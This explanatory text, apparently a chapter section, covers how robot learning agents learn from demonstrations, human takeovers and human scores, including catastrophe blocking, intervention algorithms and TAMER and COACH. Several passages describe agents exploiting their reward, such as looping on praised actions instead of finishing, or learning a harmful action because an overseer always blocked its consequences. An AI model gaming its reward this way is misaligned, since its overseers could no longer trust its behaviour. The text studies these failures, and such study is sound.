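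The memory card example shows why the set is large. Suppose the arm can take three routes from state A. It can line up the card and press it in (A→C→D), touch the rim first (A→B→C→D), or press from the rim and tilt the card (A→B→E). The episode ends when the card is seated or tilted, and γ is 0.99. The table gives the return of each route under four candidate rewards.

| Candidate reward | A→C→D (demonstrated) | A→B→C→D | A→B→E |
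|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a seated card | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 1 for a seated card, −1 for touching the rim | 0.99 | −0.02 | −1 |
| −1 for every movement | −1.99 | −2.97 | −1.99 |
| 0 for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The demonstrated route is optimal under all of these rewards, so the recording cannot rule any of them out. But training an agent on them can produce very different behaviour. An agent trained to minimise movements would score just as well by tilting the card, because that also ends the episode after two movements.

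The first two rewards lead to the same behaviour here but not everywhere. Suppose a bracket on another motherboard blocks the direct approach, so the arm must either go via the rim in three movements or take a five-movement detour. Under the first reward, the rim route returns 0.98 and the detour 0.96, so the agent would touch the rim. Under the second, the rim route returns −0.02, so the agent would take the detour. One more demonstration, on this second board, would distinguish between the two rewards.

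Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that such experiments can remove all the ambiguity that matters, given enough freedom to choose the environments. The scale of the reward and a constant added everywhere remain unknown, but neither affects behaviour in their setting, because the task never ends. In a task that can end early, the constant does matter. For example, adding 1 to every step of the first reward would make the longer route by the rim better than the demonstrated one.

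Ambiguity is harmless if the agent only has to do the same task in the same environment. Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or distance from other cars. If the agent matches the expert's average total for each feature, it earns the same average return whatever the weights are. Their algorithm can therefore perform about as well as the expert without recovering the expert's reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that other feedback can also narrow down the possible rewards. If a person gave a low score to an insertion that touched the rim, that score would favour the second reward in the table over the first.

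### Seeding the replay buffer

If the task already has a reward, the demonstration can show the agent where that reward is instead of having to reveal one. The example demonstration left two records in the buffer, one for lining the card up from state A and one for pressing it in from state C.

Suppose all the action values start at zero and the learner uses Q-learning with α = 0.1. The first time it draws the second record, the value of pressing in state C rises to 0.1. After 50 draws it reaches 0.995. Draws of the first record carry that value back to state A, long before random movements would be likely to seat the card.

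These records cover only the actions the person took, so the network's value for pressing down in state B is still an untested estimate. Q-learning takes a maximum over all actions, so one overestimated action can distort the values of earlier states. An agent that practices corrects the error by trying the action and seeing the result. Otherwise the overestimate can persist, which is why seeding the buffer with a few successes works best as a start to reinforcement learning rather than a replacement for it.

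### Whether the demonstrator's skill caps the agent

The common objection that an agent taught by demonstrations can never become better than its teacher is largely true of pure copying. The guarantees discussed above all concern how far the clone falls short of the expert, and a clone that perfectly reproduced the person's mixture of actions would also reproduce the slips and earn the same average return. Designers can raise this limit a little by discarding the worst recordings. A clone can also beat its demonstrator by always choosing the person's most common action, which removes occasional slips, but the result of Sriraman and colleagues shows that this can take many recordings in a long task.

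An agent that starts reinforcement learning from demonstrations can outperform the demonstrator, because it is trained to increase reward rather than to imitate the person. If someone takes 200 steps to insert a card and the agent finds a way to do it in 50 during practice, discounting makes the faster method worth more, so training favours it even though nobody demonstrated it. The agent still has to find that method, and its reward has to be right.

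Inferred rewards can also let an agent outperform its demonstrator, particularly when the demonstrations vary in quality and a person has ranked them. Suppose the person ranks insertions of 300, 200 and 100 steps from worst to best. A reward model fitted to this ranking may learn that shorter is better, and an agent trained on it may then find a 60-step insertion that beats every demonstration. The method relies on the learned trend still matching better performance beyond the range of the demonstrations. If the faster insertions also used more force, the model could learn to reward force, and the agent would then press harder than anyone had shown it to. Some of the extra information comes from the ranking, which is a form of assessment, and not from the demonstrations alone.

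### What the recordings leave out

Successful demonstrations contain few failures, so they rarely show an agent which actions to avoid or how to recover from a mistake, and adding more of them helps little. The problem is worse when the demonstrator is skilled and stays out of trouble, as the expert did in the Mario game.

Designers can instead ask for more varied demonstrations, for instance by starting some insertions with the card already on the rim. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning keeps compounding errors under control if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the expert's usual path and the expert reliably steers back towards it. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) recommends deliberately exploratory data for the same reason. But the designer has to guess in advance which mistakes the agent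 will make, whereas DAgger finds them by running the agent.

More varied demonstrations do not help with anything the person cannot do. Someone steering a robot arm with a 3D mouse cannot demonstrate a correction that must happen faster than human reaction time, or a press that depends on forces they cannot feel through the mouse. They may still be able to judge whether a part was inserted well, and an agent that practises on its own could use that judgement to learn a movement the person cannot perform.

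## What interventions teach an agent and what they cost

Someone who intervenes decides when to step in and what to do once in control. They can do one well without doing the other well. For example, a supervisor may see at once that a robot arm is about to jam a part, then steer it away clumsily. Algorithms differ in which of the two decisions they rely on.

### When the person steps in and what they do

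Let g(s) be the probability that the person is in control in state s, and π_h(a|s) the probability that the person then chooses action a. The actions that reach the robot follow a mixture of the person's policy and the agent's:

π_mix(a|s) = g(s) π_h(a|s) + (1 − g(s)) π(a|s)

Kelly and colleagues set g to 0 in the states the person considers safe and to 1 everywhere else. *Q-OIL* lets g depend on the last several states and actions, because people often watch a robot for a while before judging it.

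In the memory-card example, state B is the card resting on the rim of the slot. The early policy presses there with probability 0.60, shifts sideways with probability 0.30 and lifts with probability 0.10. The chance of a takeover, from the formula given earlier, is 46%. If the person always shifts sideways when taking over, the arm shifts 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.30 = 62% of the time. Without the person it would shift only 30% of the time, so the success rate under supervision overstates what the policy can do alone.

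An overseer who sees each action before it runs can replace only the bad ones, whereas a takeover replaces good and bad choices alike. Suppose they block every press and lift the card instead. The arm then never presses in state B, shifts 30% of the time and lifts 70% of the time. But the overseer needs time to inspect each action, which is possible in a slowed-down game but usually not with a moving arm.

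Blocking an action prevents harm but records only that the action was rejected, while a correction also shows how to recover, such as by moving the card into line with the slot (state C). A substitute action chosen only because it is safe, such as lifting, can prevent the damage without bringing the card any closer to the slot.

### Blocking actions to prevent harm

Saunders and colleagues tested blocking in three Atari games, defining one outcome in each as a catastrophe. In *Pong*, the catastrophe was moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen. In *Space Invaders*, it was shooting the agent's own defensive barriers, and in *Road Runner*, it was losing a life on the first level. Two of the researchers acted as overseers, watching every frame for about the first 4.5 hours of training, with the game slowed down so that they could react. When they blocked an action, the game received a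 safe one and the agent received a penalty in place of the game's reward.

A classifier then learned to imitate the overseers' decisions and replaced them for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. Because a missed catastrophe was much worse than a needless block, the researchers tuned the classifier to block too often rather than too rarely, as long as the agent could still learn the game.

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, the agents in *Pong* and *Space Invaders* caused none and still learned to play well. In *Road Runner*, the death rate fell from one in every 200 frames to one in every 10,000. The imitator was less reliable in states unlike those in its training data. After the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels among the 20,000 training frames for *Road Runner*, the retrained imitator let through a twentieth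 as many deaths as before.

One imitator can oversee several agents. The *Pong* imitator learned from a single agent's behaviour, but it blocked every catastrophe by agents with other network designs and by one with a different learning algorithm. It even stopped an agent that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. People therefore do not have to repeat the oversight for each new agent on the same simple task.

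If engineers have a reliable model of the machine, software can block unsafe actions without imitating a human. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods that allow an action only if every state it could lead to is safe and leaves a safe action available. As long as the model covers everything that affects safety, such a check never accepts a harmful action, though it may reject harmless ones. In the paper's tests on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, replacing unsafe actions worked better on average than moving them to the nearest safe action or removing them from the agent's options beforehand. A human overseer is most useful where no such model exists, but can't provide the same guarantee.

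### Why penalties alone did not last

Large penalties for catastrophes may not be enough to let an overseer soon stop blocking. Saunders and colleagues first trained agents under a human who blocked everything dangerous, then continued training with penalties alone. In *Pong* and *Road Runner*, the penalty exceeded the most reward an agent could earn in an episode, so causing a catastrophe could never benefit the agent. The agents learned to avoid catastrophes most of the time, but the rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the games.

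The cause could have been ordinary randomness, since a policy that assigns probabilities to actions will sometimes pick an unlikely one. To check, the researchers took an agent that had mastered *Pong* under blocking and counted how often it still attempted a catastrophe. They switched off its learning, its randomness, or both:

| Attempted catastrophes per episode | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
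| Agent draws its actions at random from the policy | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Agent always takes the most likely action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while the agent was still learning, but switching off learning did, which suggests that the agent was forgetting. An agent that has learned to stay away from the bottom of the screen stops receiving penalties for going there. Its network keeps changing as it learns other parts of the game, and nothing in its recent experience preserves the old lesson. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to the catastrophic action drifted between about one in a billion and 0.3. When the probability was near 0.3, the agent would soon try the action again, receive the penalty and relearn to avoid it.

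The evidence for forgetting comes only from *Pong*. The failure in *Space Invaders* may be due to a weak penalty, because the learning algorithm clipped every reward to +1 or −1 and the penalty could not outweigh the rest of the game. In all three games, the remedy was to keep the imitator in place permanently. Penalties can still be useful alongside blocking. Krasowski and colleagues found that adding a penalty whenever the safety check intervened improved training.

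### What constant watching costs

The imitator needs examples of catastrophic actions, and the overseer has to sit through everything that happens between them. Saunders and colleagues estimate the total time as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person needs for each observation, ρ is the number of observations for every attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes the imitator needs to see. In *Pong*, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120. Multiplying them gives 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

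That cost was low because the untrained agent kept attempting catastrophes. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid them, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had begun with an agent that was already this careful, the same 120 examples would have taken

0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9,600,000 seconds

This is about 110 days of continuous watching, or more than 330 eight-hour shifts, to teach the imitator one very simple rule. The more careful the agent is, the longer a person has to watch to get each example.

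Faster overseers would help only partly. Even at 0.1 seconds per observation, which the researchers treat as the limit of human speed, the total would be two weeks. They suggest reducing N with classifiers that learn from fewer examples, or reducing ρ with agents that seek out catastrophes early, while the overseer is there to block them. The overseer could also take breaks when the agent is far from danger, but the program that decides when to call them back must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

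The formula also understates the difficulty when dangers appear late in a task. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms, some of which have ledges the player can fall from, agents at the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimate that overseeing those frames would take a person at least a year.

### Four ways to learn from a takeover

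A correction leaves more to learn from than a block, but algorithms disagree about what it means. In the memory-card example, the arm lowers the card from state A onto the rim (B), and the person takes over and shifts it into line (C). The learner can treat this event as a demonstration, as a complaint about the robot, as ordinary experience or as a suggestion of something to try:

| Treatment of the takeover | Immediate effect on the learner | Assumption about the person |
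|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Makes shifting more likely in B | Their actions are close to the best available |
| Negative reward | Lowers the value of moving from A onto the rim | They step in when the robot is doing badly |
| Replay data | Moves the value of shifting in B towards what the shift led to | Some of their actions lead somewhere useful |
| Exploration bonus | Also makes shifting look better than it is for a while | Their actions are worth trying |

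HG-DAgger, the method of Kelly and colleagues, treats interventions as demonstrations. It discards the steps the robot controlled and adds the steps the person controlled to all earlier demonstrations. It then retrains the policy with the same log loss as behaviour cloning, which makes the person's actions more likely in the states where the robot got into trouble. The method never compares the person's action with the robot's, so it depends on the person acting well.

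Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a simulated road with parked cars roughly every 30 metres. They cloned an initial policy from 10,000 labelled steps, then ran five training rounds, each adding up to 2,000 more. HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than either DAgger or further cloning, as measured by collisions and road departures. The last round produced fewer labels than planned because the car had stopped getting into situations that needed intervention.

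They also made some use of the timing of interventions. Their policy consisted of several neural networks, and they recorded how much the networks disagreed each time the person took over. They averaged the last quarter of these records to set a threshold above which disagreement signals danger. They proposed that a finished policy could hand control to a more cautious controller when disagreement exceeds this threshold.

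**Negative reward.** RLIF ignores whether the person steers well and learns from the timing. It runs off-policy reinforcement learning with the reward

r = −1 for the step just before a takeover, and 0 for every other step

The agent learns to avoid takeovers and needs no other reward. *RLIF* assumes that people take over with a high probability β when their own action would be better than the robot's by more than some margin δ, and with probability 1 − β otherwise. It typically sets β to about 0.95 in simulation.

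Experiments with simulated experts in *RLIF* show how much an agent can learn from the timing of interventions. On a walking task, the weakest expert scored about 20 on a scale where 100 is a good reference policy. With this expert, RLIF reached 103 and HG-DAgger reached 12. When the same expert stepped in at random moments, RLIF scored only 19, so its success depended on the timing. The advantage disappeared with an expert that scored about 110. RLIF then reached 109, and a version of HG-DAgger with frequent random takeovers reached 113. However, the simulated experts were unusual because they decided when to step in using an accurate estimate of action values, even when their own actions were poor. RLIF did worse as that estimate became less accurate.

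RLIF also worked with a real person. One operator supervised a robot arm as it learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and after about 20 minutes of training the arm succeeded every time. The success rate on a cloth-unfolding task was 95%.

The penalty can land on the wrong action. In the memory-card example, the person takes over in state B because they expect the arm to press. The step just before the takeover is lowering the card from A onto the rim, so RLIF stores

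(A, lower, −1, B)

Touching the rim is harmless if the arm then shifts sideways. Once the arm learns to do this, the person will stop intervening, and new records with a reward of 0 will gradually outweigh the old one. Until then, the agent may avoid the rim altogether.

**Replay data.** An off-policy learner can store the person's action as if the robot had chosen it and move its estimate towards

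r + γQ(s′, a′)

where r is the real task reward and a′ is an action the current policy would take in the next state. Luo and colleagues use corrections this way. The learner doesn't assume that the person's action was good. If the shift leads to a useful state, its value rises, and if it leads nowhere, its value stays low. In return, the task must have a reward of its own, and the estimates may need many steps to become accurate.

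Luo and colleagues recommend making short, specific corrections and letting the robot explore between them. They advise against repeated long takeovers that guide the robot to success, because these make the learner overestimate its values, especially early in training.

**Exploration bonus.** Q-OIL treats the correction as a hint. It trains two critics on the same data. The task critic learns from the task reward alone. The optimistic critic adds a bonus b to every step the person took:

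- Task critic: Q_task(s, a) → r + γQ_task(s′, a′)
- Optimistic critic: Q_opt(s, a) → r + b + γQ_task(s′, a′) for the person's steps, and the same without b for the robot's

The policy follows the optimistic critic, with a mild additional pull towards copying the person's actions.

Suppose the arm has never seated the card, so all its values are zero, and the bonus b is 0.2. After the takeover, the optimistic critic values shifting in B at 0.2 and everything else at 0, so the arm will try shifting. The task critic still values shifting at 0. With a single critic, the bonus would spread back to earlier actions, and lowering the card onto the rim would gain a value of 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198. The arm would then learn to lower the card onto the rim because doing so had led to a takeover. This is why the optimistic critic takes its estimate of future value from the task critic.

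The average bonus shrinks as the robot gathers its own experience. If the person supplied 10 of 100 records of shifting in state B and the robot supplied the other 90, the average bonus is 0.02. *Q-OIL* tested bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5 in simulation and found that success hardly changed with two critics but fell at the higher bonuses with one critic.

### How people actually intervene

The study in *Q-OIL* tests these assumptions on eight people experienced in steering robots remotely. They supervised 24 training runs, which produced about 200,000 recorded steps, about 40,000 of them under human control. To judge the decisions, the researchers trained a strong policy for each task and used its action values as a reference.

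Just before a takeover, the robot's latest action was almost as good as at other times, but its progress over the preceding steps had levelled off or reversed. People were reacting to this lack of progress rather than to a single bad action. The researchers had introduced participants to an intervention protocol beforehand, which may have influenced when they stepped in.

A model that predicts interventions from stalled progress did better than one that uses the quality of the latest action, but neither was accurate. On new data, the progress model caught 61% of the steps at which people intervened, but only 17.5% of the steps it flagged were real interventions. The action-quality model caught 45%, and 11% of the steps it flagged were real. Much of why people intervene at a particular moment remains unexplained.

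People were worse at correcting the robot than at choosing when to intervene. Their corrections were better than the robot's action in only 51.8% to 69.9% of cases. On average, the corrections implied about 3.2 times as many steps to the goal as the best action would need, compared with 1.9 times for full human demonstrations. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from the goal than it had been at the start.

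Some of this gap may reflect differences in strategy. If the reference policy grasps an object from the left and the person prefers the right, the person's action can score poorly even though it would eventually work. The participants also could not rotate the gripper. Still, a stuck robot is likely to be in an awkward position, and recovering from that position is harder than performing the task from a good start.

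If a learner treated takeovers as demonstrations, between 30% and 48% of the actions it copied would be no better than the robot's own. Four people then trained robots on two simulated tasks with six methods, and HG-DAgger learned something useful but did not do as well as Q-OIL.

Humanoid robots make the problem worse. In *ROVE* (2026), an operator wearing motion-capture equipment and a headset takes over a humanoid with dexterous hands. At the start of each takeover, the operator hesitates, pulls the hands back or gets used to the robot's posture. A policy trained with HG-DAgger on these takeovers often copied the hesitation. On both tasks, wiping a whiteboard and putting bread in a toaster, it did worse than the original policy, which had learned from demonstrations alone.

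The findings are a weaker objection to a penalty at the start of the takeover. People do step in when things are going badly, as RLIF assumes, but the mistake may have happened ten or twenty steps earlier. Temporal-difference learning can pass some of the penalty back to earlier actions. With γ = 0.99, an action ten steps before the penalised one can receive about −0.90 if it reliably leads to the same takeover. However, this takes many updates, and in the trial with four people RLIF failed to learn within 8,000 to 12,000 steps.

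*ROVE* moves the penalty to the end of the adaptation period, when the operator starts to make steady progress. It subtracts 500 at that point and 1 at almost all other steps. If that point comes 100 steps before success, the first step of the real recovery has a return of about −100, while a state 20 steps earlier has a return of about −620. The learner therefore treats the robot's failure and the operator's fumbling as equally undesirable and favours the actions that follow. Over three rounds of training, success rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard and from 57% to 87% on the toaster. The method works only if people mark the end of adaptation sensibly.

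Treating takeovers as replay data tolerates bad corrections best, because the learner finds out what each action led to, but learning takes longer. With the same four people, this method also failed to learn within the limit, and it needed much more human help than Q-OIL. However, that limit was short compared with the 1 to 2.5 hours of practice that Luo and colleagues allowed their robots on most tasks.

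A bonus is intermediate in its tolerance of bad advice. Suppose the person lifts the card in state B, where lifting is worth 0.50 and shifting is worth 0.80. With a bonus of 0.2, lifting appears to be worth 0.70, so the arm still prefers to shift once it has learned these values. With a bonus of 0.5, lifting appears to be worth 1.00, and the arm chooses it until the person's share of the lifting records falls below 60%, which brings the average bonus below 0.3. The bad advice therefore delays learning but has no permanent effect.

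Q-OIL did best in the trials. Its success rates on three real tasks were 10 to 50% higher than its competitors', and it needed almost 30% less human effort. On two tasks for a two-armed robot, it completed the whole task in 50% and 70% of attempts, against 0% and 30% for an otherwise very similar method without the bonus. The second comparison rests on only ten attempts per method. The same researchers designed Q-OIL around their study of the eight participants, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

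### Crediting the proposed or the executed action

When someone replaces an agent's action, the record can include either the action the agent proposed or the one the robot carried out. Recording the wrong one can teach the agent the opposite of what happened.

Suppose the arm proposes to press in state B, but the person shifts the card instead, and the card arrives in C, which the agent values at 0.85. If the learner records the executed action, it stores (B, shift sideways, 0, C) and moves its estimate for shifting towards 0.99 × 0.85 = 0.84. If it records the proposal, it stores (B, press down, 0, C) and moves its estimate for pressing towards the same 0.84, although the true value of pressing is 0.20. The arm would then learn to press because someone had always prevented the consequences, and it would tilt the card when nobody intervened.

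Penalizing the proposal counteracts this only if the penalty is large enough. A penalty of 0.3 reduces the learned value of pressing to 0.54, which is still higher than the 0.50 for lifting. It takes a penalty of 0.64 to lower the estimate to its true value. Saunders and colleagues avoided this problem in *Pong* and *Road Runner* by making the penalty larger than anything the agent could earn.

Recording the executed action is safer if the person will eventually leave. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, prove that Q-learning on executed actions converges to the correct values for the task as it would be without an overseer, so the resulting policy acts as though nobody will override it. This holds because the update rule does not depend on who chose an action.

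The proof requires the learner to keep seeing every action in every state. An overseer who always blocks pressing in state B violates that condition. The agent never finds out what pressing does there, so its estimate remains a guess and it may keep proposing the action indefinitely. An overseer who is better at preventing harm therefore leaves the agent with less experience of that harm to learn from.

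If the overseer will stay for good, recording proposals can be reasonable, because pressing in state B leads to C if someone always steps in. Langlois and Everitt note that a designer can treat the override as part of the environment, and the agent then learns to take it into account. Saunders and colleagues kept their imitator running permanently, so their agents never had to act without it. With a human overseer, the penalty also accounts for the person's effort, since otherwise the agent would have no reason to avoid needing help.

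Several recent methods store both actions but use them differently. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, train the critic to give the human action a value of +1 and the replaced action a value of −1:

minimise (Q(s, human action) − 1)² + (Q(s, robot's proposal) + 1)²

The agent learns without a task reward. Temporal-difference learning spreads values across states, and a cloning term keeps the policy close to the person's behaviour. A four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot learned to follow a person or to move forward without collisions, each within 15 minutes.

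This assigns a value to an action that never ran, only because the person rejected it. It provides information that executed actions don't, but it assumes the person always ranks the actions correctly. With corrections like those of the eight participants in *Q-OIL*, a third or more of the pairs could be in the wrong order. This may have been less of a problem for the mobile robots, because steering around an obstacle is easier than manipulating an object with a gripper.

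Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, keep the rejected action away from the critic. Only the executed action and its real result affect the action values. The policy then receives a separate push towards the person's action and away from the rejected one, with a strength that depends on

σ(Q(s, human action) − Q(s, current policy's action))

where σ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If the policy would still press in state B, the strength is σ(0.80 − 0.20), or about 0.65. Once it has learned to shift, the strength drops to 0.50. The push therefore weakens as the robot catches up but never vanishes in states where someone has intervened. In trials on three real tasks, the robot learned faster and needed less help than with earlier methods.

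### Automating the takeover

Learning more from each correction reduces the number a person has to make. Another approach is to let software make most of them. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, built a system that watches for the same sign that people seem to respond to, a robot that has stopped making progress. It estimates the value V of the robot's situation at each step and computes a risk

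R = (1 − V) × Σ γᵢ(ε − ΔVᵢ)

Here ΔVᵢ is the change in value i steps ago, ε is the progress the system expects per step, and the weights γᵢ shrink for older steps. A single bad moment, such as the contact before an insertion, adds little to the risk, which builds up over a long stall. When the risk is high enough, the system searches its memory of past interventions for a similar failure, picks a good state that followed it, and steers the robot towards that.

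Suppose ε is 0.02, the weights fall by a tenth per step, and the value has been stuck for five steps. The risk is about 0.048 at a value of 0.41, but only about 0.008 at 0.90, because the factor 1 − V reduces the risk assigned to stalls near the goal. This avoids interrupting a robot that is about to succeed, but an arm holding the card nine-tenths of the way in could also stall for longer before being interrupted.

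On five real tasks, including inserting a memory card, the share of steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%, and average success rose from 81% to 88%. With 20 test attempts per task, the seven-point rise could easily be chance, so the reduction in human effort is the stronger result. However, the system needs recordings of earlier successes, failures and interventions before it can start, which moves some of the human work to an earlier stage.

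A fixed system can become a poor match for a robot that keeps improving, because help that prevents repeated failures early in training may later deprive the robot of practice. *UniIntervene++* therefore learns during training when to help. At each decision point, it chooses among the robot's own policy, a controller that returns the arm to the path of a successful demonstration, and a program that combines ready-made movements. It receives a small penalty each time it chooses either of the last two. It also sets aside periods in which the robot must act alone, and lengthens them when the robot does well.

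On a partly different set of five tasks, humans controlled the robot for 0.77% of steps, compared with 54.03% under the method of Luo and colleagues and 18.84% under the earlier UniIntervene. The average success rate was 89.67%, compared with 83.67% for each of the other two methods, though the earlier UniIntervene was still slightly better at wiping a whiteboard. The method of Luo and colleagues needed far more help here than in the earlier tests, where the rate was 34.3%, which suggests that these rates depend heavily on the tasks and the operator's habits.

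These percentages include the time a person spends steering but not the time they spend watching. If a robot takes ten steps a second, a run of 10,000 steps lasts about 17 minutes. The person steers for nine of those minutes at 54.03%, and for about eight seconds at 0.77%. But *UniIntervene++* keeps human takeover as a safety measure, so someone may still have to be present and attentive for all 17 minutes.

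How far automation can replace that person depends on what the interventions are for. If software overlooks a stalled robot, the robot wastes some time and someone can step in later, but overlooking a dangerous action lets the damage happen. The imitator that Saunders and colleagues used therefore had to be almost perfect.

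## What a human score tells an agent

A takeover gives the learner an action that it can copy or test, but a designer has to decide what an assessment means before an algorithm can use it. Suppose the memory-card arm shifts sideways while the card rests on the rim of the slot (state B), and the person watching approves. The designer can interpret the approval in five ways:

| Interpretation | Meaning of approval for shifting in B | Assumption about the person |
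|---|---|---|
| Reward | One more unit towards the episode's total | The behaviour with the highest total is the one they want |
| Label for the immediate choice | Shifting deserves this score in B, whatever follows | They have already considered the consequences, and their scale is steady |
| Advantage | Shifting is better than what the arm usually does in B | They compare each action with the arm's current behaviour |
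| Evidence about the right action | Shifting is probably right in B | They are right with a known probability |
| Comparison | A clip with the shift contains more reward than a clip without it | They prefer the clip with the larger total |

### Praise as reward

The simplest design puts the human score h where the reward normally goes, so that the agent learns to maximise

h₁ + γh₂ + γ²h₃ + …

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone describe how a trainer could express the goal alone, for example by giving 0 for reaching it and −1 for every other step. The agent might then find a better route than the trainer knows, or a new one if something blocks the old route.

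People rarely score this way. Knox and Stone added up the scores from 46 people who had trained agents in two earlier experiments, and 45 of them had given more praise than punishment. The 45 included eight people whose *Tetris* agents cleared fewer than ten lines per game.

In a task that ends at the goal, such generosity can make finishing worth less than continuing forever. Suppose the person gives the arm +0.5 for lifting the card off the rim, as a sensible recovery, and +0.5 for lowering it again, as progress. Shifting the card into line and pressing it in earn +1 each. Each score is reasonable on its own. From state B, an arm that shifts and presses collects 1 + γ, and the episode ends. An arm that lifts and lowers the card forever collects 0.5/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, finishing returns 1.99 and looping returns 50. Looping returns more whenever γ is above about 0.71, and at 0.99 the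 final press would have to earn more than 49 for finishing to return more.

Knox and Stone call these loops "positive circuits" and tested how often they occur. They trained new agents on 19 reward models, each fitted to the scores one person had given while training a simulated car to rock its way up a hill. With γ = 1, the agents did as badly as possible at the task under all 19 models, and with γ = 0.99 they did so under 18. Yet every model predicted more praise per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched agents trained on five of the models at γ = 1, and all five were repeating such a loop.

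Those trainers had taught agents that considered only the next score, and might have scored differently if they had seen the loops. In a second experiment, 42 people therefore trained agents whose discount factor, γ, was already set to 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The agents had to cross a grid of 30 cells. Success fell as γ rose. The difference from γ = 0 was statistically significant at 0.9 and at 1 but not at 0.7, though each group had only 7 to 10 people. Some trainers seem to have adapted by punishing more. Even so, 35 of the 42 trainers' reward models contained at least one loop that earned net praise, including half of the models from people who mostly punished.

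Loops can also appear when a designer adds the scores to the task's existing reward. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues did this in *Policy Shaping*, using a simulated teacher in small versions of *Frogger* and *Pac-Man*. When feedback was rare or often wrong, the *Frogger* agent could loop endlessly if each score was worth more than 1 point. The *Pac-Man* agent moved back and forth between neighbouring cells until a ghost chased it away.

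One remedy is to have the arm start another insertion after each success, so that finishing no longer stops it from receiving reward. In the example, repeatedly lowering, shifting and pressing earns an average reward of 0.83 per movement, compared with 0.5 for looping. Knox and Stone (2014) found in *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward* that this change reduces the problem and sometimes solves it. But the problem returned when the learning algorithm updated states near the agent more often than distant ones, as algorithms for large tasks generally must.

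### Praise as a label for the current choice

Setting γ to 0 also removes the incentive to loop. The arm then compares only the next scores, and 1 for shifting beats 0.5 for lifting. This is the basis of TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, developed for trainers with no programming skills. The agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the person's score for each action, and takes the action with the highest prediction. In its simplest form, the update after each score is

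Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α[h − Ĥ(s, a)]

This is the temporal-difference rule without the value of the next state, which makes it ordinary supervised learning. The agent does not update when the person gives no score, because the person may be satisfied or have stopped paying attention.

Knox and Stone argue that the agent doesn't need to look ahead because the trainer already considers an action's later effects when scoring it. A trainer who sees the arm shift the card into line can praise the shift before the card goes in. They also found that the agent often needs no random exploration. If it keeps choosing a bad action, the trainer keeps criticising it until the agent predicts a lower score for that action than for some other one. This process fails to find good actions that the trainer doesn't know about.

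The method also fails if the person scores results instead of choices. Someone who gives +1 only when the card is seated teaches a TAMER agent to press in state C, where the card is lined up, but not how to reach that state. Because the scores describe what to do instead of what to achieve, they may also be of little use once the environment changes.

TAMER only needs its predictions of a person's scores to rank the actions in each state correctly, so the person can be generous or strict as long as they are consistent. Knox and Stone suspected that people would become stricter as the agent improved, so they chose learning methods that can follow a changing target. However, these methods still treat a lower score as evidence that the action has become worse, even if the person has only become stricter.

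### Praise as a measure of improvement

MacGlashan and colleagues treat this change in standards as information. Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), interprets each score as the action's advantage, which is how much better or worse the action is than the average result of following the agent's current policy.

Suppose three actions have values of 1, 2 and 3. A poor learner that always chooses the first has a state value of 1, so the middle action has an advantage of 2 − 1 = +1. A good learner that always chooses the last has a state value of 3, so the middle action has an advantage of 2 − 3 = −1. A person who scores by advantage would therefore praise the middle action early in training and criticise it later, even though they still value it at 2. The figure for lifting the card in the first section fell from +0.09 to −0.21 for the same reason.

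COACH is an actor–critic algorithm in which the human score f replaces the temporal-difference error, so the person takes over the job of the critic:

θ ← θ + αf ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s)

Here θ is the set of numbers that determine the policy, and the gradient ∇π(a|s) is the direction to change θ to make the action more likely. Dividing by π(a|s) compensates for the person seeing likely actions more often. If the scores equal the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, where no small change would improve it.

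The formula works with the gradual withdrawal of praise described earlier and with two other techniques from animal training. A trainer can give larger scores for larger improvements, or reward a mediocre action at first and punish it later so that the agent keeps improving.

COACH learns less if people praise every acceptable action. If someone gives +1 for both lifting and shifting in state B, regardless of what the arm usually does, the scores favour neither action on average, and the arm settles on one by chance. The person also has to know the current policy, but can only estimate it by watching the agent, which is hard when the agent acts partly at random. *Deep COACH*, the neural-network version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), therefore always takes the most likely action, even though the theory behind its update requires random choices.

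### The virtual dog

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people score an agent relative to its current behaviour by asking online workers to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them examples. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs avoided them but took a needlessly long route, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route.

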